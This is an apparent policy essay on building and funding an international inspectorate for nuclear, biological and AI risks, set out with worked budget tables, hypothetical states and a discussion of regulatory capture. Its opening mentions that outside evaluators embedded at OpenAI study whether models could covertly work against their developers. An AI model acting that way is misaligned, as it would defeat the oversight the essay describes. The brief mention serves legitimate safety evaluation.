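On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying among other things whether models could covertly work against their developers. Employees may talk to them, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI declines to vouch for something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

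In some ways these teams see more than treaty inspectors do, because six people who spend months in a company will learn things that an OPCW team could not find out in 24 hours. But their rights come from contracts that the company can decline to renew, and a company that withholds a file does not have to answer to a board of governments. The obvious step is to make the same access a condition of a developer's national licence and have the institution, instead of the company, approve the evaluators.

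Even then, the developer's government could interfere. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). This kept unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release.

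Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems wise, because even Britain, a close ally with the best-funded testing body of its kind, had to lobby for access that two private companies had previously been willing to give. A Chinese or Brazilian inspector would find it much harder to get access. An AI treaty should therefore require governments to let their developers cooperate, as well as requiring developers to admit inspectors.

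### Choosing sites for a small inspectorate

Even with access to every site, a combined institution could not visit them all. The following illustrative example applies the nuclear average of about 11 field days per site to biology and AI, using the counts of level-4 laboratories, developers and chip factories given earlier. The other numbers are assumptions, including 3,000 level-3 laboratories, 100 large AI data centres and 60 research groups whose experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily.

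At the nuclear rate of 11 days per site, the biological and AI sites would need 35,651 field days a year, about two and a half times what IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Level-3 laboratories would account for 33,000 of those days, though many are hospital laboratories that would gain little from international inspection. The ten AI developers would get only 110 days in total. If each had six embedded evaluators working 200 days a year, as METR's team at Anthropic might, the total would be 12,000 days. An equal rate per site would therefore give many laboratories too much inspection and AI developers too little.

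Suppose the institution has 20 inspectors for biology and AI who each spend 100 days a year in the field, for a total of 2,000 field days. A workable rule would be to make annual visits to any site where one accident, theft or concealed project could cause a disaster abroad. Inspectors would choose at random among sites that mainly serve to confirm somebody else's declaration. The institution would leave the remaining laboratories to national authorities, which it would inspect.

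| Target | Assumed number | Days at the nuclear rate | Days under the selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-4 laboratories | 51 | 561 | 408 (all, 8 days each) |
| Groups running transmissibility experiments | 60 | 660 | 480 (all, 8 days each) |
| Level-3 laboratories | 3,000 | 33,000 | 288 (audits of 24 national authorities, 12 days each) |
| Frontier developers | 10 | 110 | 440 (all, 44 days each) |
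| Large AI data centres | 100 | 1,100 | 80 (20 drawn by lot, 4 days each) |
| Advanced chip factories | 20 | 220 | 0 (sales records only) |
| Reserve for suspicions and return visits | | | 300 |
| Total | | 35,651 | 1,996 |

Eight person-days are enough for four people to spend two days at a laboratory, as in the 2001 draft, and 44 are enough for a team of four to spend 11 days at a developer. That gives the team far less access than an employee has, so it would have to rely on embedded evaluators for most of the year and question them as well as the company.

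The audits of national authorities are the most debatable item. Twenty-four audits a year would reach each of 100 countries about once every four years. If the institution instead spent those 288 days on four-day visits to level-3 laboratories, it could make 72 visits a year, and an average laboratory would wait more than 40 years. Auditors could join the national inspectors at two laboratories chosen by the auditors, to see whether the visits were thorough. But an audit works badly when the authority is protecting the laboratory, and the institution would then have to use its reserve.

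Governments would also argue over which research groups belong among the 60. The rule should define the experiments rather than name the institutes, and a technical committee should be able to update the definition. Otherwise, a group could escape annual visits by moving to a building with a lower safety level, as three of Norvania's eight groups effectively have.

The selection rule needs a procedure for refusals. Suppose the director of the Karsholm Institute keeps inspectors out of one room because it contains an unpatented vaccine strain. Norvanian officials can offer managed access, perhaps letting one inspector in while the vials stay covered. If the director still refuses, the officials can seek a warrant or suspend Karsholm's licence. If they side with the director, Norvania has broken its own duty, and its government must explain itself to the institution's board.

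Suppose the lots then pick a data centre in Velland that Tessaly uses. Velland has no obligations to the institution, and the building's owner has signed no agreement with it. Norvania can still make Tessaly's licence conditional on using only data centres that admit inspectors. Tessaly would then have to put that condition in its contract with the owner or move its training elsewhere. This would work only if losing the licence were worse for Tessaly than moving.

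## Deciding who pays

An inspectorate can have good access and still run out of money. In 2026 the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW warned their members of this danger. A combined institution would run the same risk, though it could seek money from research funders and AI developers as well as from governments.

### National dues at the IAEA

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €171.4 million of this to verification and much of the rest to nuclear safety, power, medicine and farming. Members kept the total at its 2025 level without allowing for inflation, which left the agency with 3.8 percent less each year than its staff had proposed.

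The agency relies on voluntary contributions for much of its other work. For 2026, it needed donors to fund €159.4 million of activities and €28.2 million of investment that the regular budget does not cover. It expected another €129.1 million for technical cooperation, the practical help that attracts many members.

In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat at the International Atomic Energy Agency, write that the big Western contributors insisted on flat budgets for decades, and that some governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. They warn that such payments can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A combined institution would do better to pay for all its inspections from the regular budget and leave donors to finance training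 courses.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) bases each member's share on the UN scale, which depends on national income, population and debt. The largest payer, the United States, pays 22 percent at the UN but 25 percent at the IAEA. The 21 members at the bottom of the scale pay 0.001 percent each. To make the shares add up to 100 percent, the agency multiplies every other member's UN rate by about 0.962. China pays 20 percent at the UN, so its IAEA rate is about 19.2 percent. Together the two countries owe roughly 44 percent, close to the 45 percent that Carlson and Tilemann give.

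The agency calculates the charge for safeguards separately. For decades most developing countries paid less than their normal rate towards inspections, presumably because they had few nuclear plants and saw inspection as a service to others. Members have been phasing out this discount since the 2000s, but the last group to receive it still pays 88 percent of its normal rate in 2026. Thirty-two other members make up the difference.

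The €171.4 million for verification comes to about €132,000 for each of the roughly 1,300 sites that IAEA staff visited in 2024. This is only a rough guide to what inspection costs, since the money is for 2026 and the site count is from 2024. The figure leaves out voluntary contributions and the agency's general management, but includes a lot of work done away from the sites, such as analysing samples and satellite images. Costs also vary as widely between sites as inspection days do. The same money comes to about €12,000 for each of the 14,000 field days that Nuclear Engineering International reported for 2023.

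The hypothetical biology and AI inspectorate had 1,996 field days to share out, which would cost about €24 million a year at €12,000 a day. The cost might be higher, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more at a developer than at an international agency.

### Governments that pay late

In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented. By June more than half the members had not paid, including some with the largest dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Grossi told the Board that the agency could fund its operations only until mid-August.

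The Korea Times column blames the United States and China for most of the shortage. The agency's only sanction is to take away the vote of a member more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann think this has prevented long defaults, but a government can pay a year late every year and never lose its vote. They describe the delays as bullying that could influence the agency's priorities.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is smaller and had less time to adjust. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to Greg Koblentz, an outside expert cited in the Times of Israel's *Missing US payments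 leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The remaining €13.6 million would be about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, enough for about five weeks' spending.

Dallafior said operations would pause in December while her staff revised their plans for 2027. The pause would include visits to Syria, where inspectors and the new government had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Voluntary donations had covered part of the cost of those visits, but did not protect the visits from a shortfall in the regular budget.

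Washington's reported limits on funding for weapons inspectors probably have more to do with resentment of the wider UN system than with a low opinion of the inspectors. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself described two leading non-proliferation agencies as directly advancing American security. Schaefer (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States pays more towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other countries combined. The smallest contributors pay less than $40,000 a year and have the same vote in the General Assembly.

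Grossi, then a candidate for UN secretary-general, expressed some sympathy for this view. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* quotes him saying of the withheld payments, "I don't find it illogical", though he added that members were obliged to pay their dues.

The UN's penalties have done little to change American behaviour. In January 2026, the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The next largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million and had lost its vote. The penalty depends on how many years' dues a country has missed, so Venezuela reached the limit first, though it owed less than 2 percent as much. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* puts all unpaid regular dues at about $2.8 billion by the end of April. The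 Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* describes how the General Assembly changed its financial rules in June to ease the cash shortage for a while.

A combined institution could charge interest on late contributions. The ITU charges members 3 percent a year from the fourth month and 6 percent from the seventh. At those rates, a government that withheld €75 million for a full year would owe about €2.8 million in interest. That might persuade a finance ministry to pay in March instead of November, but it would not move a president who is withholding the money to make a point. Although the ITU charges interest, its debtors owed it 36.6 million Swiss francs in March 2026, according to another ITU document. More than a third of that was owed under repayment agreements that had already failed.

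### Laboratories and the people who fund them

The Biological Weapons Convention costs governments very little by comparison. Its support unit sent five officers and an intern to run the annual meeting in December 2025, according to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The unit may have had other staff, but it is tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The unit has since gained a post, but the convention's budget is probably still in the low millions.

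The convention's members share these costs much as they do at the UN, and *Latest Information*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes a preliminary bill for each country for 2026. Even a tenfold increase in these bills would be small for most governments. Agreement would be harder to get than money, because members decide by consensus. The 2025 meeting, which was responsible for the convention's budget, could not agree on its own programme of work.

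Charging the laboratories would raise little money and do some harm. If an inspection cost €132,000, the average for nuclear inspections, a research group would spend a third of a €400,000 grant on it. Some groups would stop their dangerous experiments, which might be welcome, but others would try to avoid registering. A hospital laboratory that handles tuberculosis would have to recover the cost from patients or from its health ministry.

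Research funders could pay instead. If the largest funders spent €20 billion a year on the life sciences and gave 0.1 percent of it to the institution, that would raise €20 million, and no laboratory would receive a bill. The funders would need their governments' permission to spend research money abroad, and the arrangement would not cover work that drug companies or armies pay for. Companies could pay a separate fee. Defence ministries would have to pay through national dues, since few would want a published invoice showing how many laboratories they have.

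### Three existing charges on private companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, recovers nearly all its budget from the organisations it regulates. In the 2025 fiscal year, it charged $318 an hour to review an application or inspect a particular plant. It also charges an annual fee for each operating power reactor, which was about $5.5 million in 2024. The commission recalculates the fees every year, within limits that Congress sets, and invites public comment.

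The NRC collects the fees, but they go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the commission may spend. A reactor owner therefore cannot bargain with the commission over the commission's budget. An owner that does not pay risks losing its licence, which is worth far more than the fee. Universities and other non-profit educational institutions are exempt from the annual fee, so the exemption that laboratories would need already exists.

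The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug that needed clinical data, plus an annual fee for each product on the market. Congress renews the system every five years and sets the rules for calculating total revenue. The agency publishes the rates, collects the money, and will not accept an application from a company that owes fees. Congress also required a minimum level of spending from taxes, so that fees would add to public money instead of replacing it.

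Before each renewal, however, the FDA negotiates an agreement with the industry on the fees and the agency's performance goals, including deadlines for reviewing applications. Fees now provide well over half the money for reviewing drugs, so the agency could hardly do without them. Nuclear plants can object to the NRC's fees, but they do not help set the commission's timetable.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds collect a levy across borders to compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member country must contribute in proportion to the amount. Most contributors are refineries, oil companies and power companies.

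Governments report the receivers and their tonnages to the main fund. The member states' assembly sets the total the fund needs for the year, and the fund's secretariat invoices the companies directly. If the assembly set a total of £10 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate would be two-thirds of a penny per tonne. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes would owe about £67,000. Companies that pay late owe interest, and the fund can sue them in their national courts.

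The government does not normally have to pay a company's debt, although it can volunteer to. It must, however, make sure that companies meet their obligations. If it fails to report its receivers and the fund loses money as a result, the government may have to make up the loss. Some governments have still been years late with their reports, which makes it hard for the fund to invoice the companies missing from them.

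Oil receivers are convenient to charge because a refinery cannot easily leave the coast where people need its fuel. The levy also works without the two biggest economies. The United States has its own compensation fund, and China takes part only for Hong Kong. When the main treaty took effect in the 1990s, it temporarily capped the share paid by receivers in any one country at 27.5 percent of total contributions, mainly because Japan imported so much oil.

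### The evidence on drug fees

The FDA's fees made reviews faster. The agency used the money to hire several hundred more staff. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Approval times had already been falling before 1992, but Ernst Berndt and colleagues allowed for this trend in a 2005 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* and still found that the fee laws had sped up the decline.

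Whether the speed harmed patients is much less clear. The General Accounting Office compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after. Companies withdrew 3.1 percent of new drugs from the earlier period for safety reasons, and 3.5 percent from the later one. Those percentages represent only six and nine drugs, so the difference could easily be chance. Berndt and colleagues also found no significant difference.

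In a 2014 article in *Health Affairs*, Cassie Frank and colleagues looked at warnings as well as withdrawals for 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. After up to 16 years, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved under the fee system had left the market or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label, compared with 21.2 of every 100 earlier drugs. But the FDA became more willing to require warnings in those years, and a 2007 law gave it more power to do so, which would raise the later figure even if the drugs were equally safe.

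Daniel Carpenter and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 by comparing drugs approved at different points before their deadlines. If deadlines made reviewers hurry, drugs approved just before them should have had more safety problems. Drugs approved in the final two months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect might have been slight or very large.

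FDA staff replied in the same journal that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected some of their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, he and different co-authors published another analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. However, neither study could fully rule out that the drugs approved near the deadline were difficult cases from the start.

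Even if the fees caused some harm, their benefits may have outweighed it. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The 56,000 figure is on the high side for withdrawn drugs, because it attributes every year lost to them to the fee laws, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

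The evidence gives more reason to worry about deadlines than about the companies' money. The NRC charges its licensees without negotiating a timetable with them. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but developers would certainly ask for deadlines. Waiting for a licence costs Tessaly nearly $7 million a day in lost sales, so it would pay a higher fee for a faster answer. The FDA had a public reason to hurry, because patients benefit when a good drug arrives early, but the early release of a dangerous model has no such benefit to set against the risk.

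### Four ways to pay for AI oversight

State dues are the simplest option, since they need no new tax and give no company a financial hold over the inspectors. But they would make taxpayers in Angola and Timor-Leste help fund the supervision of some of the world's richest companies. The budget would also depend on governments that already pay their IAEA and OPCW dues late.

A company fee makes developers pay for oversight. If AI oversight costs $100 million a year and there are ten frontier developers, each could pay a flat fee of $10 million. That would be 0.05 percent of Tessaly's $20 billion turnover, but it might be a serious expense for a newcomer with one good model and few customers. The largest companies might welcome a flat fee for that reason. Charging by the hour, as the NRC does for some of its work, would be fairer because a company with more models to inspect would pay more,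 but it would also give companies an incentive to argue for fewer inspections.

A levy on compute would come closer to charging for the potential danger. National regulators could collect it from developers, based on the computing operations they use for training, or from data centres, based on the chips they contain. Collecting it from chip makers would also be cheap, because there are so few of them. A surcharge of 0.05 percent on $200 billion of AI chip sales would raise $100 million. Hospitals and weather services would also pay it when they bought advanced chips, and Chinese chip makers selling at home would avoid it unless China joined.

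Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with less compute, and so pay less. Companies would have a reason to understate how much compute they use, although inspectors could check their figures against chip makers' sales records.

A levy on revenue charges companies according to their ability to pay. At 0.1 percent of worldwide turnover, Tessaly would owe $20 million. AI revenue would be difficult to separate from other revenue, though, especially at a company like Google that puts its models into search and advertising. The levy would also raise nothing from a model that a developer uses only internally, or from an open-weight model that it gives away.

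The European Commission has already had trouble with a similar charge. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision. Each platform's fee depends mainly on its number of users and is capped at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income. A platform that made a loss could therefore pay nothing, and profitable ones paid more to make up the difference. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had adopted the method through the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place temporarily so the Commission could correct this. An AI levy based on profit would leave out more of the industry, since several frontier developers have made large losses while growing very quickly.

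A small levy would give a company little reason to move abroad, though governments often worry that it will. Suppose a compute levy would cost Tessaly $15 million a year if every country collected it. Norvania could collect only $4.5 million, because 70 percent of the company's compute is in Velland, and Tessaly could avoid even that by moving the rest. But moving data centres to save $4.5 million would be foolish, because Tessaly earns more than that by starting sales a day earlier. A strict licence would give it a much better reason to leave. The risk of companies leaving would also grow if governments used the levy to raise billions for other purposes, as finance ministries might want to do once it existed.

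Governments can still reduce the risk by charging companies according to where their customers are. Countries in the certification scheme buy $3 billion of Tessaly's services a year. A levy of 0.1 percent on those sales would raise only $3 million, but Tessaly could not avoid it by moving a computer to Velland. To avoid it, Tessaly would have to give up those customers, much as an oil company would have to give up its port.

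The best arrangement for AI is probably a levy on sales in member countries, with a minimum fee for any developer that trains a very large model. The minimum would cover companies that use their models internally or give them away. The institution's board should set the rate in advance, and national authorities should collect the levy and make payment a condition of the developer's licence or market access. Companies could comment on the calculation, as reactor owners do, but not negotiate over what the inspectors will deliver. If a company failed to pay, the country collecting from it should owe the money, a stricter rule than the oil funds have.

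### One budget under three formulas

Suppose a combined institution has 180 members and spends €300 million a year: €150 million on nuclear oversight, €60 million on biology and €90 million on AI. Two members host nearly all the frontier AI developers. Both have nuclear weapons, so they accept few nuclear inspections. Thirty others have large civilian nuclear industries, and the remaining 148 have few reactors and almost no frontier AI.

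Under the national-income formula, these groups of governments pay 45, 35 and 20 percent. Under the workload formula, each government pays for inspections in its own country. The two AI hosts pay €15 million for nuclear sites, €18 million for laboratories and €72 million for AI. For the same three categories, the 30 nuclear countries pay €120 million, €24 million and €13 million, and the others pay €15 million, €18 million and €5 million. Under the holder-pays formula, the sites and companies pay everything.

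| Payer | National income | Inspection workload | Holder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of the 2 AI hosts | €135m | €105m | 0 |
| Governments of the 30 nuclear countries | €105m | €157m | 0 |
| Governments of the other 148 countries | €60m | €38m | 0 |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | 0 | €150m |
| Laboratories | 0 | 0 | €60m |
| AI developers | 0 | 0 | €90m |

If contributions were based on national income, the 30 nuclear countries would pay €52 million less than their inspections cost. The two AI hosts would cover €30 million of the shortfall, and the 148 other members, including nearly all the poorest, would cover €22 million. Poor countries would therefore help pay for inspections in rich countries with many reactors, the kind of unfairness the IAEA's relief for developing countries was supposed to reduce.

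The totals also don't show that other countries subsidize AI oversight in the two host countries. That oversight costs €72 million, but the host governments pay only 45 percent of the €90 million AI budget, or €40.5 million. Taxpayers elsewhere pay the other €31.5 million to supervise companies whose profits mostly go to shareholders in the host countries. The hosts pay €52.5 million more than their share of the nuclear work, which more than offsets this subsidy, so they would probably reject any complaint about AI funding.

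The workload formula removes these subsidies but gives governments a financial reason to avoid inspection. A government could cut its bill by declaring fewer sites, and one that came under suspicion would have to pay for the extra inspections. Iran, for example, could have cited an unpaid bill as another reason to keep inspectors out. The two AI hosts would also save money by exempting their weapons programmes, because uninspected sites would add nothing to their bills.

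If the holders paid, the average nuclear site would owe about €115,000, which is trivial for a power station but a burden for a university research reactor. Some 3,100 laboratories and research groups would owe about €19,000 each, and many could not pay. Ten AI developers would owe an average of €9 million. Holders of one hazard would not subsidise holders of another, but state-owned nuclear companies and public laboratories would pass much of the cost back to their governments.

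A mixture avoids the worst results. Governments could pay for the nuclear and biological work according to national income, with relief for poor countries that have few sites, and AI developers could pay for the AI work. Before any relief, the two host governments would owe €94.5 million, the 30 nuclear countries €73.5 million, the other countries €42 million and the developers €90 million. For biology alone, the hosts would pay €9 million more than their own inspections cost, which seems a reasonable contribution to preventing pandemics.

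The mixture protects the institution less well against the loss of one large payer, because a government could withhold its own dues and also order its companies not to pay the AI levy. Suppose the bigger host owes 25 percent of the governments' dues and its companies owe 60 percent of the levy. Under the national-income formula, the host could withhold €75 million, a quarter of the budget. Under the mixture, it could withhold €52.5 million in dues and its companies another €54 million, for a total of €106.5 million, more than a third of the budget.

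Collecting the levy where customers live would reduce the loss. If 40 percent of the levy came from sales inside the bigger host, its government could hold back €36 million of it instead of €54 million. The total loss would then be €88.5 million, still more than if contributions were based on national income. A cap like the old one on oil receivers could reduce the host's share further, but the other members would have to pay more.

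The institution would therefore need a reserve of about €90 million, or 30 percent of its annual budget, to get through a year without its largest payer. The OPCW's reserve, which ran out, was about 10 percent of its budget. A 10 percent surcharge on every bill would raise the €90 million in three years if the largest payer kept paying during that time.

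## Guarding against capture

A reserve fund would protect the combined institution if a member stopped paying, but holders can also weaken an inspectorate in less visible ways, by choosing its leaders, supplying its information or helping to write its rules. Any of these may lead to capture, or may only make inspectors better informed, so a designer needs a way to tell which has happened.

### A test for capture

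Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the regulated industry instead of the public, through the industry's own intent and action. They want anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, precisely enough that someone else could dispute it. The accuser should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

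A rule that happens to suit an industry does not meet this standard, and neither does an official's honest mistake. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who in 1892 wrote to advise a client against seeking the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' views over time. His letter is evidence only of what he expected, although scholars have long quoted it as proof of capture.

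Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation still does some good, though less than it should. Moss and Carpenter think that most or perhaps all regulation is weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is much rarer. People who discover influence over a regulation often recommend abolishing it, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

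The test is very demanding. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that the editors doubted whether any case would pass it without dispute. They thought the closest case was the US Civil Aeronautics Board in the early 1970s, when it decided which airlines could fly where. Identifying the public interest is usually the hardest part. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket looking for it in the laws that elected politicians have passed. An international institution could use its treaty in the same way, although companies may have helped draft that too.

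Suppose Norvania's AI regulator cuts the wait for a licence from three months to one after Tessaly asks it to. If the regulator hired more evaluators and still runs every test, Tessaly has influenced it without capturing it. If the regulator dropped tests that the law requires, and letters show that Tessaly persuaded it to, there is good evidence of capture. If it had dropped them before Tessaly asked, because its budget ran out, the public is just as badly protected, but the regulator needs more money rather than ethics rules.

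A designer can take precautions without this much proof, but a government that accuses the institution of capture in order to leave or stop paying should have to provide it.

### Governments that pay, appoint and vote

Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about industry, but they accept that other interests can capture a regulator. In the nuclear field, a government is the most likely to do so. Capture is harder to identify there because governments also own the institution. A majority that votes for fewer inspections may be acting unwisely but within its rights. Capture requires more than that, such as a few members making the staff depart from the treaty for those members' own benefit.

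In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW. It accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its dues, about 22 percent of the budget. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was building a case for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international administrative tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and had damaged the independence of international officials.

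The pressure on Bustani is well documented, but there is little evidence of how it affected inspections. His successors had a clear reason to be careful with Washington, though that doesn't prove they changed a finding. A leaked American cable from 2009 described Yukiya Amano, who was about to take over the IAEA, as "solidly in the U.S. court" on important decisions, including Iran. Like Olney's letter, the cable is better evidence of what somebody expected than of what happened afterwards.

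Governments can also influence an inspectorate by lending it staff. Many of the UN inspectors who searched for weapons in Iraq in the 1990s were on loan from their governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained of spying for years, sometimes to excuse its own obstruction, and it now had some evidence. Later that year the UN replaced the inspection commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees. A combined institution might want to borrow AI specialists from national testing institutes, since that would be cheaper than hiring them, but their home governments would still control their careers.

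### Promotion and policing in one agency

A government can also weaken oversight by giving a regulator a second job. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry. Critics in the 1960s thought the commission was too lenient on radiation, reactor safety and the choice of sites.

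The commission had tried to keep regulation and development apart. In 1961 it put them under different managers, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to another location, but this did not satisfy its critics. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories questioned its assurances about emergency cooling. The commission itself asked for a legal separation in 1973. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). It gave regulation to the new NRC and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. By then both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the split.

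People still dispute whether the old commission regulated badly. A columnist in Public Utilities Fortnightly sees no evidence that it was less than scrupulous, and complains that the NRC has made new reactor designs too difficult. He has a point about the evidence, since having two conflicting duties doesn't prove that the commission neglected one. But NRC material describes widespread criticism of the dual mandate as a conflict of interest, and even the industry gains little from a regulator whose assurances few people believe.

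The separation has not permanently kept promotion out of the NRC. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 an executive order required decisions on new reactors within 18 months, and the next month President Trump dismissed a commissioner.

The IAEA still has a duty both to promote nuclear technology and to control it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* describes its mission as "to promote and control the atom", and Amano changed the agency's motto to "Atoms for Peace and Development". CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* (2024) objected to the agency co-hosting a summit in Brussels to promote nuclear energy, arguing that spreading civil nuclear technology undermines efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

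The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission only partly fits, because the IAEA does not license reactors. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), governments have refused to give a multilateral body that power because they feared that a binding minimum standard would be hard to raise later and would blur each state's responsibility for its own plants. The IAEA does review the safety of national programmes, and governments that export reactors urge their customers to host these reviews, sometimes before the first plant is complete. A favourable review reassures the public and helps the sale. An agency that wants nuclear power to grow therefore has a reason to be lenient, although this does not show that the IAEA has been.

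Some evidence suggests that the IAEA's help carries its own risk. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that countries receiving its assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that want a bomb also have more reason to ask for such assistance, so the help may not have caused the weapons programmes. Either way, the finding is about what countries did with the help, not whether inspectors went easy on them.

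Abolishing the IAEA's promotional work would remove the reason many countries belong. A combined institution could offer vaccines or cancer treatment, but manage and fund this work separately from its inspections. It should be much more careful about AI. If it both spread access to advanced models and judged whether they were safe, it would be in nearly the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission was.

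### Scientists who review their peers

In the life sciences, the person best qualified to judge a dangerous experiment often runs similar ones and applies to the same funder. Many American universities have a biosafety committee of at least five members, only two of whom must come from outside the university. Even without lobbying, the members may share the applicant's belief that the research should go ahead.

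In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. In March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

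Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to the NIH, which administered the board, that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. Members who changed their votes said they did so because of new information, including that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Policy did move in the direction the funder and the scientists wanted, but the new data might have moved it anyway.

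From 2017 a committee in the US health department reviewed proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, but the funding agency sent it very few, and it saw no others. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the policy did not explain how likely the danger had to be before an agency should refer a project. The same month, the health department's inspector general criticised the NIH's monitoring of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed part of its grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. One of EcoHealth's progress reports had arrived almost two years late. These findings are evidence of poor supervision, which can happen without capture.

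Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would give an independent board, rather than the funding agencies, the power to block federal money for high-risk experiments. Supporters argue that an agency that chose a project, paid for it and has to defend it before Congress should not also decide whether it is too dangerous. Opponents reply that the NIH already employs the experts, that a new board would have to recruit from the same small field, and that a broad definition of risk could delay ordinary vaccine research.

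The May 2025 executive order on dangerous research gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy, and they missed the deadline. Paul's bill does not appear to have become law. As of late 2026, funding agencies therefore probably still have most of the control over which projects get a special review.

The most useful change would be to have an independent office decide which projects need outside review, because a funder that makes this decision itself can avoid review by deciding that a project doesn't need it. NIH scientists could still advise on the projects the office selected.

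### How AI companies gain influence

AI companies have much more money than virologists and usually know more about their models than any official does. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the companies' influence through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly to American congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees, with a few Europeans. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered.

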